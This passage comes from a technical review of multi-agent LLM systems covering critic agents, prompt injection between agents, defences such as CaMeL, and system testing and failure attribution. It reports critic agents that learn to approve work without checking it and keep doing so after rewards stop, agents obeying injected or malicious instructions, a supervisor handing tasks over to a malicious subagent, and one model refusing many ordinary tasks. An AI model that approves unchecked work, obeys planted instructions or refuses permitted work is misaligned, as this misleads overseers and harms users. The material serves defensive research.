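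Luo and colleagues then trained the model with a different reward. An agent without the complete log lost a point for accepting, even if the work was correct, and scored zero for rejecting. An agent with the log gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. They also rewarded the agents for getting their own tasks right, because training without this reward had made the agents worse at them. After 192 practice runs of six episodes each, both agents accepted without the log in only 1.0 per cent of episodes. Their success rate on their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0 to 86.5 per cent.

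An agent that rejected everything would also do well on that measure. Runs in which the agents could send complete logs provided a better test. When a log arrived, the trained agents accepted the work 92.3 per cent of the time, about as often as before training. Across both kinds of run, they rejected 70.4 per cent of faulty work, up from 25.0 per cent. But the evidence comes from one model, one game and ten test sequences, and the method needs a rule that software can check.

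### Is this collusion?

Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive whenever both agents accept without the log, whatever the reason. Collusion usually means a secret agreement, though economists also speak of tacit collusion, where firms keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to do the same. Neither meaning fits this game well, because an agent that accepts can expect 8.7 points for its verdict regardless of what the other agent does.

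The agents' behaviour didn't depend much on a cooperative partner either. When Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with a trained one that nearly always rejected, the untrained agent still accepted without the log in 69.0 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent when paired with another untrained agent. It would probably have stopped if it had been returning a favour.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, found similar results in a version of the game with three other models. The study saved the histories of 45 pairs once both agents had accepted unverified work in two episodes, then stopped the rewards and replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh one. The remaining agents kept accepting unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of their verdicts, depending on the model. The new agents never did, so a willing partner wasn't enough to make a fresh critic accept unverified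 work.

Nine of the 45 pairs made an explicit agreement. One Gemini agent wrote, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". "Collusion" fits those pairs better, although this agent openly gave the practical reason that full logs couldn't be sent. For the others, "learned approval without checking" is more accurate. Cahyono thinks the behaviour began as a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, and that the real problem is that it persists after the rewards stop.

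While the rewards continued, replacing one agent often failed to end the mutual acceptance. Both agents were regularly accepting each other's work again within five episodes in half of the runs with GPT-6-Luna and in 28 of 30 with the other two models. Calling the behaviour a pact could therefore mislead, because the word suggests that replacing one agent would end it. Telling the original pairs that the rewards had stopped also had little effect, and they still accepted each other's work in 56, 97 and 100 per cent of episodes, depending on the model.

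Clearing both agents' memories after the rewards stopped ended the behaviour in every pair. Deleting only their private notes usually didn't end it, which suggests that the agents had also picked up the habit from other parts of the record. The most practical remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Once Cahyono told the agents that they could send complete logs, they accepted only two of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work, even though their memories were intact.

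Builders should check that honest work can satisfy the critic's rule. They should also grade the critic on whether it examined the evidence, because it can reach the right verdict by guessing.

It is doubtful whether this failure is emergent. A fresh agent passes a short test, but a single critic might learn the same habit if a person gave it the same feedback. A direct test would have one critic judge a fixed series of work over ten episodes, with no second agent learning alongside it.

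### Critics that reject sound work

Gaps in a critic's knowledge can also make it too strict. A critic that solves each problem itself will reject a right answer whenever its own is wrong. If the generator is right on 95 per cent of questions and the critic on 85 per cent, the critic can agree with at most 90 per cent of the generator's answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. If a builder upgrades the generator but keeps the old critic, the critic will therefore probably reject more good work.

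Long rubrics increase the risk of false rejections. If a critic fails a sound notice on each criterion 5 per cent of the time, independently, the notice passes a rubric with five criteria 77 per cent of the time, but one with twenty only 36 per cent of the time. The builder can reduce false rejections by letting only serious faults block a notice and treating the rest as suggestions.

A rule can also be too literal. When Luo and colleagues let agents send complete logs, their software looked for an exact copy, so it treated complete logs with extra formatting characters as missing. These cases made up 36.4 per cent of the trained agents' supposedly unverified acceptances in those runs.

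A critic told only to find problems may keep demanding changes because it has no way to say that a draft is good enough. The builder can allow "no changes needed" as an answer and, after the first round, limit the critic to checking whether the generator fixed the earlier faults or introduced new ones. A fresh copy of the critic that hasn't seen the earlier rounds should still give the final verdict.

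Notices that staff have already approved are useful for testing the critic. If the critic rejects many of them, its standard is probably too strict. If it recommends a change and then rejects that change in the next round, more revision won't help, and the harness should send the notice to a person.

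## Hostile instructions passed between agents

Mistakes usually pass from planner to executor by accident, but an outsider can use the same route on purpose. Suppose the hotel executor for the Paris trip opens a listing that contains a sentence telling AI agents to book a more expensive room. This is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an agent reads as data. It works because a model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

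Splitting the job limits the damage at first. The hotel executor has no payment tool while it searches, so the sentence can't make it buy anything. But its report goes to the planner, which writes the instructions for the agents that can pay. If the planner copies the sentence into those instructions, the paying agent receives it as an order from the planner, with no sign that it came from an outside web page.

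Agents tend to obey hostile instructions from other agents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a malicious request when another agent made it, and the request needed no special wording to get past the model's safety training. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the same behavior in hierarchies, where subagents follow an orchestrator's instructions without checking them.

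Hostile instructions can also reach a generator through its critic. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that hostile feedback can lead a generator to drop its safety limits. If the airline's critic looked up refund rules on a page that customers could edit, a customer could influence the critic's comments, and the generator would treat those comments as corrections.

### PEAR without attacks

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *PEAR*, a benchmark for teams with one planner and one executor. It has 84 ordinary tasks: 14 in banking, 17 in the workplace chat program Slack, 20 in travel, and 33 with calendars, email and files. They took the tasks from AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark for single agents, revised them and dropped some that never succeeded. Software checks the final answer and the state of the simulated accounts.

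The tests covered 23 pairs of models from four families, and a weak planner generally did more harm than a weak executor. With GPT-5-mini in both roles, the team completed 70.2 per cent of tasks. Using the smaller GPT-5-nano as executor made no clear difference, at 71.8 per cent, but using it as planner cut completion to 48.7 per cent. The contrast was smaller for Gemini, where a team with 2.5 Flash in both roles completed 64.4 per cent. Substituting the older 2.0 Flash lowered that to 40.8 per cent as executor and 33.8 per cent as planner, so a builder can't assume that a cheap executor is harmless. The Claude and DeepSeek experiments add little here because they included no really weak model.

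In a separate experiment with more rounds, Dong and colleagues varied which agent could see the earlier steps of the same task. Giving this memory to the planner alone raised success by roughly 10 to 30 points for most of the nine pairs, and by 34 for one. Without it, a planner that revises its plan probably has trouble telling which steps are complete.

They conclude that the executor doesn't need a memory, and for most pairs, giving it one added little. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and 2.5 Flash as executor, the success rate was 57.5 per cent when only the planner had a memory and 79.6 per cent when the two shared one.

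### PEAR under attack

The benchmark also has 120 attack tasks, 40 for each of three goals: leaking private information, wasting computing resources, and causing harmful actions such as setting up payments to the attacker. Dong and colleagues tried three points of attack.

In the simplest case, the user makes the malicious request directly. Across three GPT pairs and three Gemini pairs, the teams carried out 81 to 93 per cent of the harmful actions and 69 to 80.5 per cent of the leaks. Attempts to waste resources succeeded 73 to 100 per cent of the time.

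The other two points of attack are the messages between the agents and an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that define its role. Dong and colleagues tested these by combining each ordinary task with ten harmful actions and ten leaks, for a total of 1,680 combinations. They used one pair from each model family: GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano as executor, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles. The table shows how often the harmful actions succeeded.

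| Where the attacker's text goes | Which agent reads it | GPT pair | Gemini pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's first input | Planner | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Planner's message to the executor | Executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| Executor's report | Planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Planner's system prompt | Planner | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| Executor's system prompt | Executor | 70.9% | 85.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that attacks on the planner are the most dangerous, because a misled planner distorts every later step. The GPT results fit this conclusion well, since all three attacks in text read by the planner were more successful than the two in text read by the executor. The Gemini results mostly do not fit it, since the planner's and executor's system prompts were equally vulnerable, and attacks in the executor's instructions succeeded more often than attacks in its report to the planner. The Gemini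 planner's system prompt was, however, more vulnerable to leaks, at 76.8 per cent against 63.2 per cent for the executor's.

When a user directly asked the GPT pair for the harmful actions, with no injection, it carried out 85 per cent of them. The 82 per cent rate for injections at the planner's input therefore mainly shows that the pair obeyed anyone who could write in a trusted place. Better training against harmful requests might lower both figures without making the agents better at distinguishing instructions from data.

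Most attackers can't write in such a place. They can plant text on a web page or in an email, but not in a system prompt or a private message between agents. The 2026 survey of threats gives a partial answer to this objection, because an agent that has fallen for an injection can pass it on through its normal messages. Even so, two things then have to go wrong:

P(attack succeeds) = P(first agent passes the text on) × P(second agent obeys it)

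PEAR measures only the second probability. If the hotel executor passed on planted text one time in five and the planner obeyed it 76 per cent of the time, the attack would succeed in about 15 per cent of attempts.

Some of the scoring also favors the attacker. One banking task counts it as a leak if the agent shows users their own account details. In a Slack task meant to waste resources, any run longer than 60 seconds counts as a successful attack, so a model could fail just by being slow. Dong and colleagues also worded the injected text differently for GPT and Gemini, so the two columns of the table can't be compared fairly. They didn't run the same attacks on a single agent, so the results can't show whether dividing the work made the system easier to attack.

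The benchmark's most surprising claim is that teams that do ordinary tasks better are also easier to attack, perhaps because they are better at following instructions of any kind. The evidence comes from only three pairs in each model family. The GPT pairs completed between 69.4 and 72.3 per cent of the ordinary tasks and between 81 and 85 per cent of the harmful ones. The differences among these pairs are about as large as the measurement uncertainty, and the GPT pair that did best on ordinary tasks wasn't the most vulnerable to harmful requests.

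### Models of 2026

Newer results are mixed on whether more skilled models are more vulnerable. In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) put a malicious subagent in a team with a supervisor and eight honest subagents. The malicious subagent tried to get involved in tasks outside its job. Acting alone, it succeeded in 73 per cent of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol as the supervisor but only 32 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Nearly all successes with GPT-5.6 Sol were takeovers, in which the supervisor gave the malicious subagent the whole task to hand out to others. The team still completed 87 per cent of its tasks, so a builder who checked only the results could easily miss the attack.

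The attacker in that study controls an agent, and so has more power than one who can only plant a web page. Some recent models seem very resistant to ordinary prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiAgentDojo, which gives AgentDojo's tools to teams in which an orchestrator directs two to four specialists. The paper tested each model on 949 combinations of an ordinary task and an injection in a tool's output. The attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Fable 5's figure may overstate its resistance, because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when they contained no injection.

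A model that resists every attack in a fixed set may still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. In the Google DeepMind study *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 attacking agents share notes and make up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. The agents tried to make the target model perform an irrelevant but harmless tool call, such as logging health data while booking a tutor. Because the call was harmless, the study tested whether the model could ignore a planted instruction, separately from whether it could recognise harm.

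Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attempt in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each did so in one. Argon resisted all of the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios when the attacker was also Argon, and in all 100 when the attackers were weaker Gemini models.

A rough calculation shows how such a model could look perfect on a fixed benchmark. If each attempt had the same chance *p* of success, then

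(1 − *p*)³²⁰ = 0.66, so *p* ≈ 0.0013

A benchmark with one attempt at each of 949 cases would record about one success, and quite possibly none. In reality, the chance of success varies between scenarios, and attackers learn from earlier attempts.

Kurakin and colleagues' test favored the attackers in some ways. The attacking agents saw how the model responded to each attempt, which a stranger who plants text on a web page usually can't, and the Gemini models ran without the separate filters that would normally help protect them. The test used single agents, so it doesn't show how much more an attacker could achieve against a team. But it casts doubt on Dong and colleagues' claim about skill as a general rule, since the most capable defender was by far the hardest to attack.

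### Fixing the plan before reading anything

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 times as much work on attacks as on defences. One group of defences uses the division between planner and executor to limit what an injection can do, rather than relying on the model to spot it.

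Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. Their simplest way to apply this to planning is to have the agent fix its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to reading it and then emailing the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient.

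A stricter design keeps untrusted text away from the planner. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the actions, while a quarantined model with no tools reads web pages, emails and files. If the quarantined model finds a price, for example, the privileged model receives only a placeholder. Ordinary software replaces the placeholder with the price when it calls the tool.

Sometimes the reader needs to return very little. To collect a month's invoices, for example, the system can start a separate reader for each file and accept only "yes" or "no" from it. Instructions in a hostile file can still get that file wrongly included, but they can't affect how the system treats the other files.

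CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the plan into a program. The privileged model writes restricted Python code that calls the tools and the quarantined model, and an interpreter runs it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models protects the choice of actions but doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data that goes into them. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the builder's policies. A policy could block an email that would send private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

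*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. When Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to every agent in a team, however, it lowered the success rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, was 13.4 points.

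Many of the lost tasks needed an extra step that became apparent only after a tool returned its result, which is the usual weakness of a fixed plan. In others, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The parent's program was already written, so it used the wrong data without detecting the error. The builder also has to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the program must handle results that the planner never sees.

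### Safe agents in an unsafe team

Peters-Gill and colleagues' more important finding is that protecting each agent doesn't protect the team. They built an orchestrator, an agent that reads a database, and an agent that sends messages, all on GPT-5.2 and each with its own CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address.

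1. The database agent's planner wrote its program without seeing the records, so the planted text didn't affect it.
2. The orchestrator's planner had also written its program in advance. The program summarised the records and inserted the summary into a message to the third agent.
3. The third agent treated that message as its user's request. Its planner read the planted instruction along with the summary and added an email to the outside address.

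Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term boundary laundering for cases where text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it passes to the next. Let *u* be the user's request, *d* the data from outside, and *f* the process by which a planner turns a request into a plan. CaMeL ensures that the orchestrator's plan is *f*(*u*), which does not depend on *d*. But if the orchestrator sends the next agent a message *m*(*u*, *d*), that agent's plan is *f*(*m*(*u*, *d*)), which an attacker can influence through *d*.

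This is one of the clearest cases of an emergent failure, because each agent keeps to its plan and follows the request it received, as CaMeL intends. A stronger model might ignore the planted instruction, but the team would still lack the guarantee that CaMeL gives each agent. The failure occurs because the handoff mixes another agent's instruction with data from an untrusted source.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits the handoff into two parts. One part carries an instruction that may depend only on trusted text, and the other carries data that the receiving planner can pass to tools but can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. In the Paris system, the planner would write "book the hotel in the attached record at the attached price" without reading the record or the price, and the record would go in the data part.

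On MultiAgentDojo, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 per cent is nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all by boundary laundering. That probably understates the danger, because the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents and nobody had adapted them to exploit the handoff. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL scored an average of 3.2 points lower than CaMeL alone, and less than one point lower with the two strongest models.

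Whether to accept the loss of completed tasks depends on what the agents can do. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks without CaMeL, so in this test adding CaMeL would have reduced the number of completed tasks with no measurable benefit. Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that a persistent attacker might still get through. The model's own resistance may be enough if the agents only search public web pages, but a builder has a much better reason to accept the loss if they can move money or send private records.

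### False data inside a correct plan

A system can follow a fixed plan correctly and still act on false information. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' calendar example, a hostile entry can still change the schedule the boss receives. In the Paris system, a hotel listing could falsely claim free cancellation. The planner would then follow its plan and book the hotel before the train, on the false assumption that it could cancel later.

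False data can also affect which of the plan's permitted steps the program takes. If the program looks for another hotel whenever the price exceeds £300, a false price in a listing can trigger or prevent that search. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and multi-CaMeL permits it because the attacker hasn't added a new step. They also acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss an indirect influence, when an untrusted value determines which of two trusted values the program uses. A fixed plan also doesn't help if the user pastes hostile text into the request, because the planner reads that text before making the plan.

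CaMeL's policies can stop some misuse of data, for example by refusing to send money to an account number that came from a web page. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments with no policies switched on, so that the results wouldn't depend on which ones they chose. Their near-zero rates therefore show only how well CaMeL protects the choice of actions.

Other measures cover different gaps. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) gave a team of six agents four of them: signed messages, filters between agents, tools limited by role, and a monitor for unusual communication. They report that the injection success rate fell from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent, although their figures for each attack type imply about 3.2 per cent. The evidence is weak because they tested models from 2024 against a fixed set of attacks and reported the highest success rate among three models for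 each attack.

A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent misled by a web page will still sign its messages, so signed messages deserve particular caution. Limits on an agent's tools still apply when the agent has been misled.

None of these measures can establish whether the hotel offers free cancellation. The Paris system needs to check that externally, such as by querying the hotel's booking system, before it asks the traveller to approve the trip. Otherwise the payment tool could enforce the approval correctly and still buy something the traveller didn't want.

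## Testing the whole system and tracing a failure

Someone eventually has to decide whether a system like the airline's may write to real passengers. Suppose the system now has three agents: a planner that reads the booking record and writes a brief for each notice, a generator that drafts the notice, and a critic that approves the draft or sends it back. The harness checks the draft's length and facts before the critic sees it.

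The person deciding whether to use the system should first write down which outcomes would rule it out, such as a notice that promises money the airline doesn't owe. Counting completed tasks isn't enough. Ma and colleagues record separately whether a workflow broke a rule, whether a later step stopped the damage, whether the damage reached the final output, and whether the system finished its task. In their simulation of a sales team, agents passed along a customer's discount request. Wrong information about the request appeared during a handoff in 96 cases, and the workflow caught 60 of them before the customer saw anything, so a tester who read only the final emails would have missed those 60.

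### Each role alone, then together

The tester first tests each role alone, using the same set of cancelled flights throughout. The generator gets briefs that staff have written and checked. The critic gets notices that staff have marked as right or wrong. Then the tester connects the planner to the generator, and finally runs all three agents together.

The separate results give a prediction for the pair. If the planner writes a correct brief 96 per cent of the time, and the generator turns 95 per cent of correct briefs into correct notices, the two together should get

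0.96 × 0.95 = 91.2 per cent

of notices right, assuming that a bad brief always leads to a bad notice. Suppose the pair manages only 84 per cent. With 200 cases in each test, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty, so the handoff is the likely cause. Perhaps the planner uses abbreviations that staff avoid. The tester can check by rewriting the planner's briefs in the staff's style, without changing the facts, and running the generator again.

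Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison using contract review. They had models review contracts alone 90 times, then put reviewers into a workflow that assigned contracts to them. In 149 of 240 runs, the workflow routed the contract away from the reviewer with access to the relevant company policy. The workflow also found the decisive problem less often than the same models did alone. More tests of the reviewers wouldn't have exposed the routing mistake, but testing the router alone might have, though only if the test included reviewers that overstated their abilities.

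A series of clean runs is weaker evidence than it looks. A system that fails 14 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of passing 20 tests in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 clean runs. When Ma and colleagues repaired their five workflows and ran each one 20 more times, the original failure disappeared from four of them and occurred three times in the fifth, the discount workflow. That is a good result for a repair, but 20 clean runs are not enough evidence for an airline to start sending thousands of notices.

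### Removing one role at a time

The tester next removes one role and repeats the same cases to find out what that role contributes. The generator reads the booking record directly when the planner is removed, and the harness sends the first draft that passes the software checks when the critic is removed. Anthropic's experience with its programming harness suggests removing only one part at a time.

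Two roles can each make up for the other's absence, so removing them one at a time can make both look useless. Suppose the full system gets 87 per cent of notices right, compared with 85 per cent without the critic, 84 per cent without the planner and only 70 per cent with the generator alone. The airline needs at least one of the two roles, but a tester who never removed both together would not learn this and might drop both.

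Adding a critic also gives the generator another chance to write, so the tester needs an extra comparison to separate the two effects. The tester can replace the critic's comments with a fixed message, such as "Please check your draft and improve it", and allow the same number of drafts. If the results stay the same, the airline is paying for a critic it doesn't need, because a second draft works as well without one.

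Average accuracy can also hide the value of a role that prevents rare but serious mistakes. If one notice in a thousand wrongly promises money, a test of a few hundred ordinary cases will probably contain no such mistakes, so the tester has to add some on purpose.

### Seeding known faults

The table shows invented results for the airline. The tester put each fault into 50 otherwise sound runs and followed it until some part of the system caught it or the notice went out.

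| Seeded fault (invented numbers) | Generator corrected it | Software caught it | Critic caught it | Reached passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief gives the wrong departure time | 0 | 50 | – | 0 |
| Brief leaves out how to rebook | 12 | 0 | 29 | 9 |
| Draft promises everyone a hotel room | – | 0 | 31 | 19 |
| All agents have an outdated refund policy | 2 | 0 | 3 | 45 |

The critic's catch rate should count only the faults that reached it. For missing rebooking instructions, the rate is 29 of 38, or 76 per cent. For the outdated policy, it is 3 of 48, or 6 per cent. Changing the critic's instructions is unlikely to help with the outdated policy, because the critic has it too. The tester should also include notices without faults, because a critic that rejected everything would catch every fault.

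It would be a mistake to add up the last column and report that 73 of 200 faults reach passengers, because that figure depends on which faults the tester chose. A better estimate multiplies each fault's natural frequency by the share that gets through. Suppose briefs leave out the rebooking instructions once in 50 notices, and the policy is out of date for one notice in 1,000. Then the expected numbers of bad notices per 1,000 are

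missing instructions: 1,000 × 0.02 × 9/50 = 3.6

outdated policy: 1,000 × 0.001 × 45/50 = 0.9

The missing instructions cause four times as many bad notices, even though the critic catches a much larger share of them. The airline might still fix the policy first if a false refund promise costs it more than four times as much as a confusing notice.

Testers can create the faults in several ways. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes adding an instruction to an agent's prompt to make an error from a list of known types. If the run then fails, the method labels that step as the cause, although the run might have failed anyway. *ReCast* (2026) describes a stricter method, used to build Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. The developers put one error into a run that had succeeded and kept the result only if the run then failed. This gives better labels for studying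 causes, but a tester who wants to know how far faults spread must also keep the runs in which the system recovered.

Seeded errors can be much easier to spot than natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier to score each step using only that step's words. On 311 runs of a text-game agent from Who&When Pro, the classifier found every seeded error, while GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found 58.8 per cent. On another collection, a similar classifier found 65.7 per cent of the seeded errors but only 20 per cent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 per cent of the seeded errors and 54.5 per cent of the natural ones. The natural errors came mostly from different kinds of task than the seeded ones, which may explain part of the contrast.

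Training a critic on seeded faults is even riskier. In the game runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the seeded error, and models trained on those runs learned to use this as a clue. The models found nearly every error until Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which lowered their accuracy by 31 to 99 percentage points. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because finding the error in them is "nearly saturated", but some of those high scores may come from clues like this one.

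The airline can reduce the problem by taking faults from old notices that staff had to correct. If it has to invent a fault, someone should write it in the style of the surrounding text. The airline should give more weight in its decision to the critic's catch rate on natural faults, even if that sample is smaller.

### Changing one condition of the interaction

The tester can then keep the agents and cases the same and change one thing about how the agents work together, such as whether the critic sees the generator's reasoning or how long the critic has to reply. Running the same cases under both conditions makes small differences easier to detect.

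Ma and colleagues show why changing two things at once is a problem. In one of their simulations, a reviewer had to find the cause of a technical incident while a colleague wrongly blamed an outside supplier. The supplier was blamed in 1.7 per cent of the official reports when the colleague was an intern, and in 20 per cent when the colleague was a vice-president with power over the reviewer. Reviewers also opened fewer of the evidence records when the vice-president made the claim.

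That comparison can't separate the effect of the title from the effect of the power, so Ma and colleagues ran 48 more trials that varied them independently. Reviewers reported a wrong cause in 13 of 24 trials when the colleague had power over them and in 7 of 24 when the colleague didn't. Grouped by title, they reported a wrong cause in 9 of 24 trials with a vice-president and 11 of 24 with an engineer. Power seems to have mattered, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

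This suggests that builders might gain less from renaming an agent than from changing what it can do to the others. Removing time pressure was the most useful change that Ma and colleagues tested in the contract workflow. It reduced misrouting and helped the system find the decisive clause.

### Where meaning changes inside a company

The discount simulation shows in more detail what agents lose at a handoff. In one run, a finance manager said in a meeting that they personally favoured an 18 per cent discount, but that the pricing committee hadn't approved it. A summary left out the lack of approval. The company's customer database then recorded the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount had been approved.

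Across 150 runs, 38 final emails gave the wrong status for the discount. The error most often began in the database's status field, where an agent had to reduce a sentence about who had said what to a single label. Before blaming that agent, a builder should check whether the field had an option such as "supported by one manager, not approved". Without one, even a better model could write a misleading record.

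Later agents also tend to pass on an improper disclosure. In the simulation where an agent asks a specialist for restricted records, the specialist disclosed protected information 73 times, and the agent that relayed its answers forwarded it 70 times. Ma and colleagues changed the workflow so that each request carried the requester's permissions. In 20 further runs, no agent disclosed anything improperly, and the system still answered the question every time.

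All five workflows were simulations, with scenarios designed to make particular failures possible, so the rates don't predict how often a company's own agents will fail. They are more useful for finding weak points, because most of the failures occurred with all ten models tested. No model was safest in every workflow. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, misrouted 17 per cent of contracts but leaked restricted information in 67 per cent of the runs that tested for it. A company that replaces one model with another should therefore retest the whole system, even if the new model has better scores.

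### Naming the failure

After a test fails, a shared set of names helps the tester group similar failures. Cemri and colleagues drew up such a list, MAST, from their runs of seven frameworks, with help from six expert annotators. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the share of failures in each of MAST's three categories, which together contain 14 failure modes.

| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
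|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8% | Breaking the task's requirements; leaving the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against the stated reasoning |
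| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early; checking nothing or too little; checking wrongly |

The annotators agreed very closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. They had revised the definitions over several rounds to improve agreement, so people using the list for the first time may agree less. The kappa also measures whether people give a failure the same name, which is easier than agreeing on its cause. A later collection has 1,642 runs, but a language model labeled them, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

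Better checks could prevent more than the 21.3 per cent of failures, because a good final check could also catch a missing requirement or a withheld fact, even though those failures began elsewhere. But a verifier can check the wrong thing. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a verifier confirmed that a chess program's code would compile but not that the game followed the rules of chess.

MAST also fits some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that keep their information private and work for different people. Some of their failures aren't on the MAST list, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability. Some failures on the list can't occur in these systems, because the agents have no shared conversation to lose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends building the first list of failures from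 the system's own logs. An airline could start with MAST and add a new type of failure whenever a real one doesn't match any on the list.

### Finding the agent and the step

It is hard to tell which agent caused a failure, and at which step. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels.

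GPT-4o was best at identifying the agent that caused a failure when it read the whole log at once, and was right 53.5 per cent of the time. It was best at identifying the step that caused the failure when it read one step at a time, but was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy in identifying the step fell to nearly zero. The results were more useful when combined across many failures. On one widely used system, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, so a builder could at least decide which agent to examine first.

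The poor result is partly due to GPT-4o being an old model and partly due to incomplete logs. Zhang and colleagues' logs often left out what each agent had received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* provides the full inputs and outputs for 220 failures, along with details of each system. Given all of that and the right answer to the task, an AI debugger correctly identified the responsible agent 65.9 per cent of the time and the step 30.3 per cent. Its accuracy on the step was 33.3 per cent when it could also rerun parts of the system, and about 17 per cent without the inputs and system details. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* still found the step much harder to identify than the agent, whatever the method.

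These scores also depend on what "responsible" means. Suppose the airline's generator invents a hotel promise and the critic approves it. The generator is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have made the run succeed. The critic is at fault under the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, because its job was to catch such mistakes and the system could still have recovered until the critic missed this one. Both labels are reasonable, but totals that combine the two sets of results are meaningless.

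*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that looking for a single cause of failure is often the wrong approach. Three experts each marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

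In and colleagues conclude that models are better at this task than earlier tests suggested. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranking of the faulty steps scored 0.44, well above the 0.13 for random guessing, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the experts' ranking. But the score measures agreement with experts who often disagreed with each other, and nobody corrected the highest-ranked steps to see whether the runs then succeeded.

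People agree more when they have to choose one critical error. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), at least two of three annotators chose the same one in 98.2 per cent of failed customer-service runs and 91.9 per cent of failed programming runs. Those runs may have involved only one agent, and two out of three is an easier standard than all three. Still, much of the disagreement that In and colleagues found was probably about secondary mistakes.

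Rerunning the system gives better evidence of what caused a failure than asking another model. The tester can return to the point just before a suspected mistake and continue 20 times with the step corrected and 20 times with it unchanged. If 16 of the corrected runs succeed and only 3 of the unchanged runs do, the step clearly matters. A single rerun proves little, because it may succeed by luck. The test works only if the tester can restore the system to its state before the suspected mistake.

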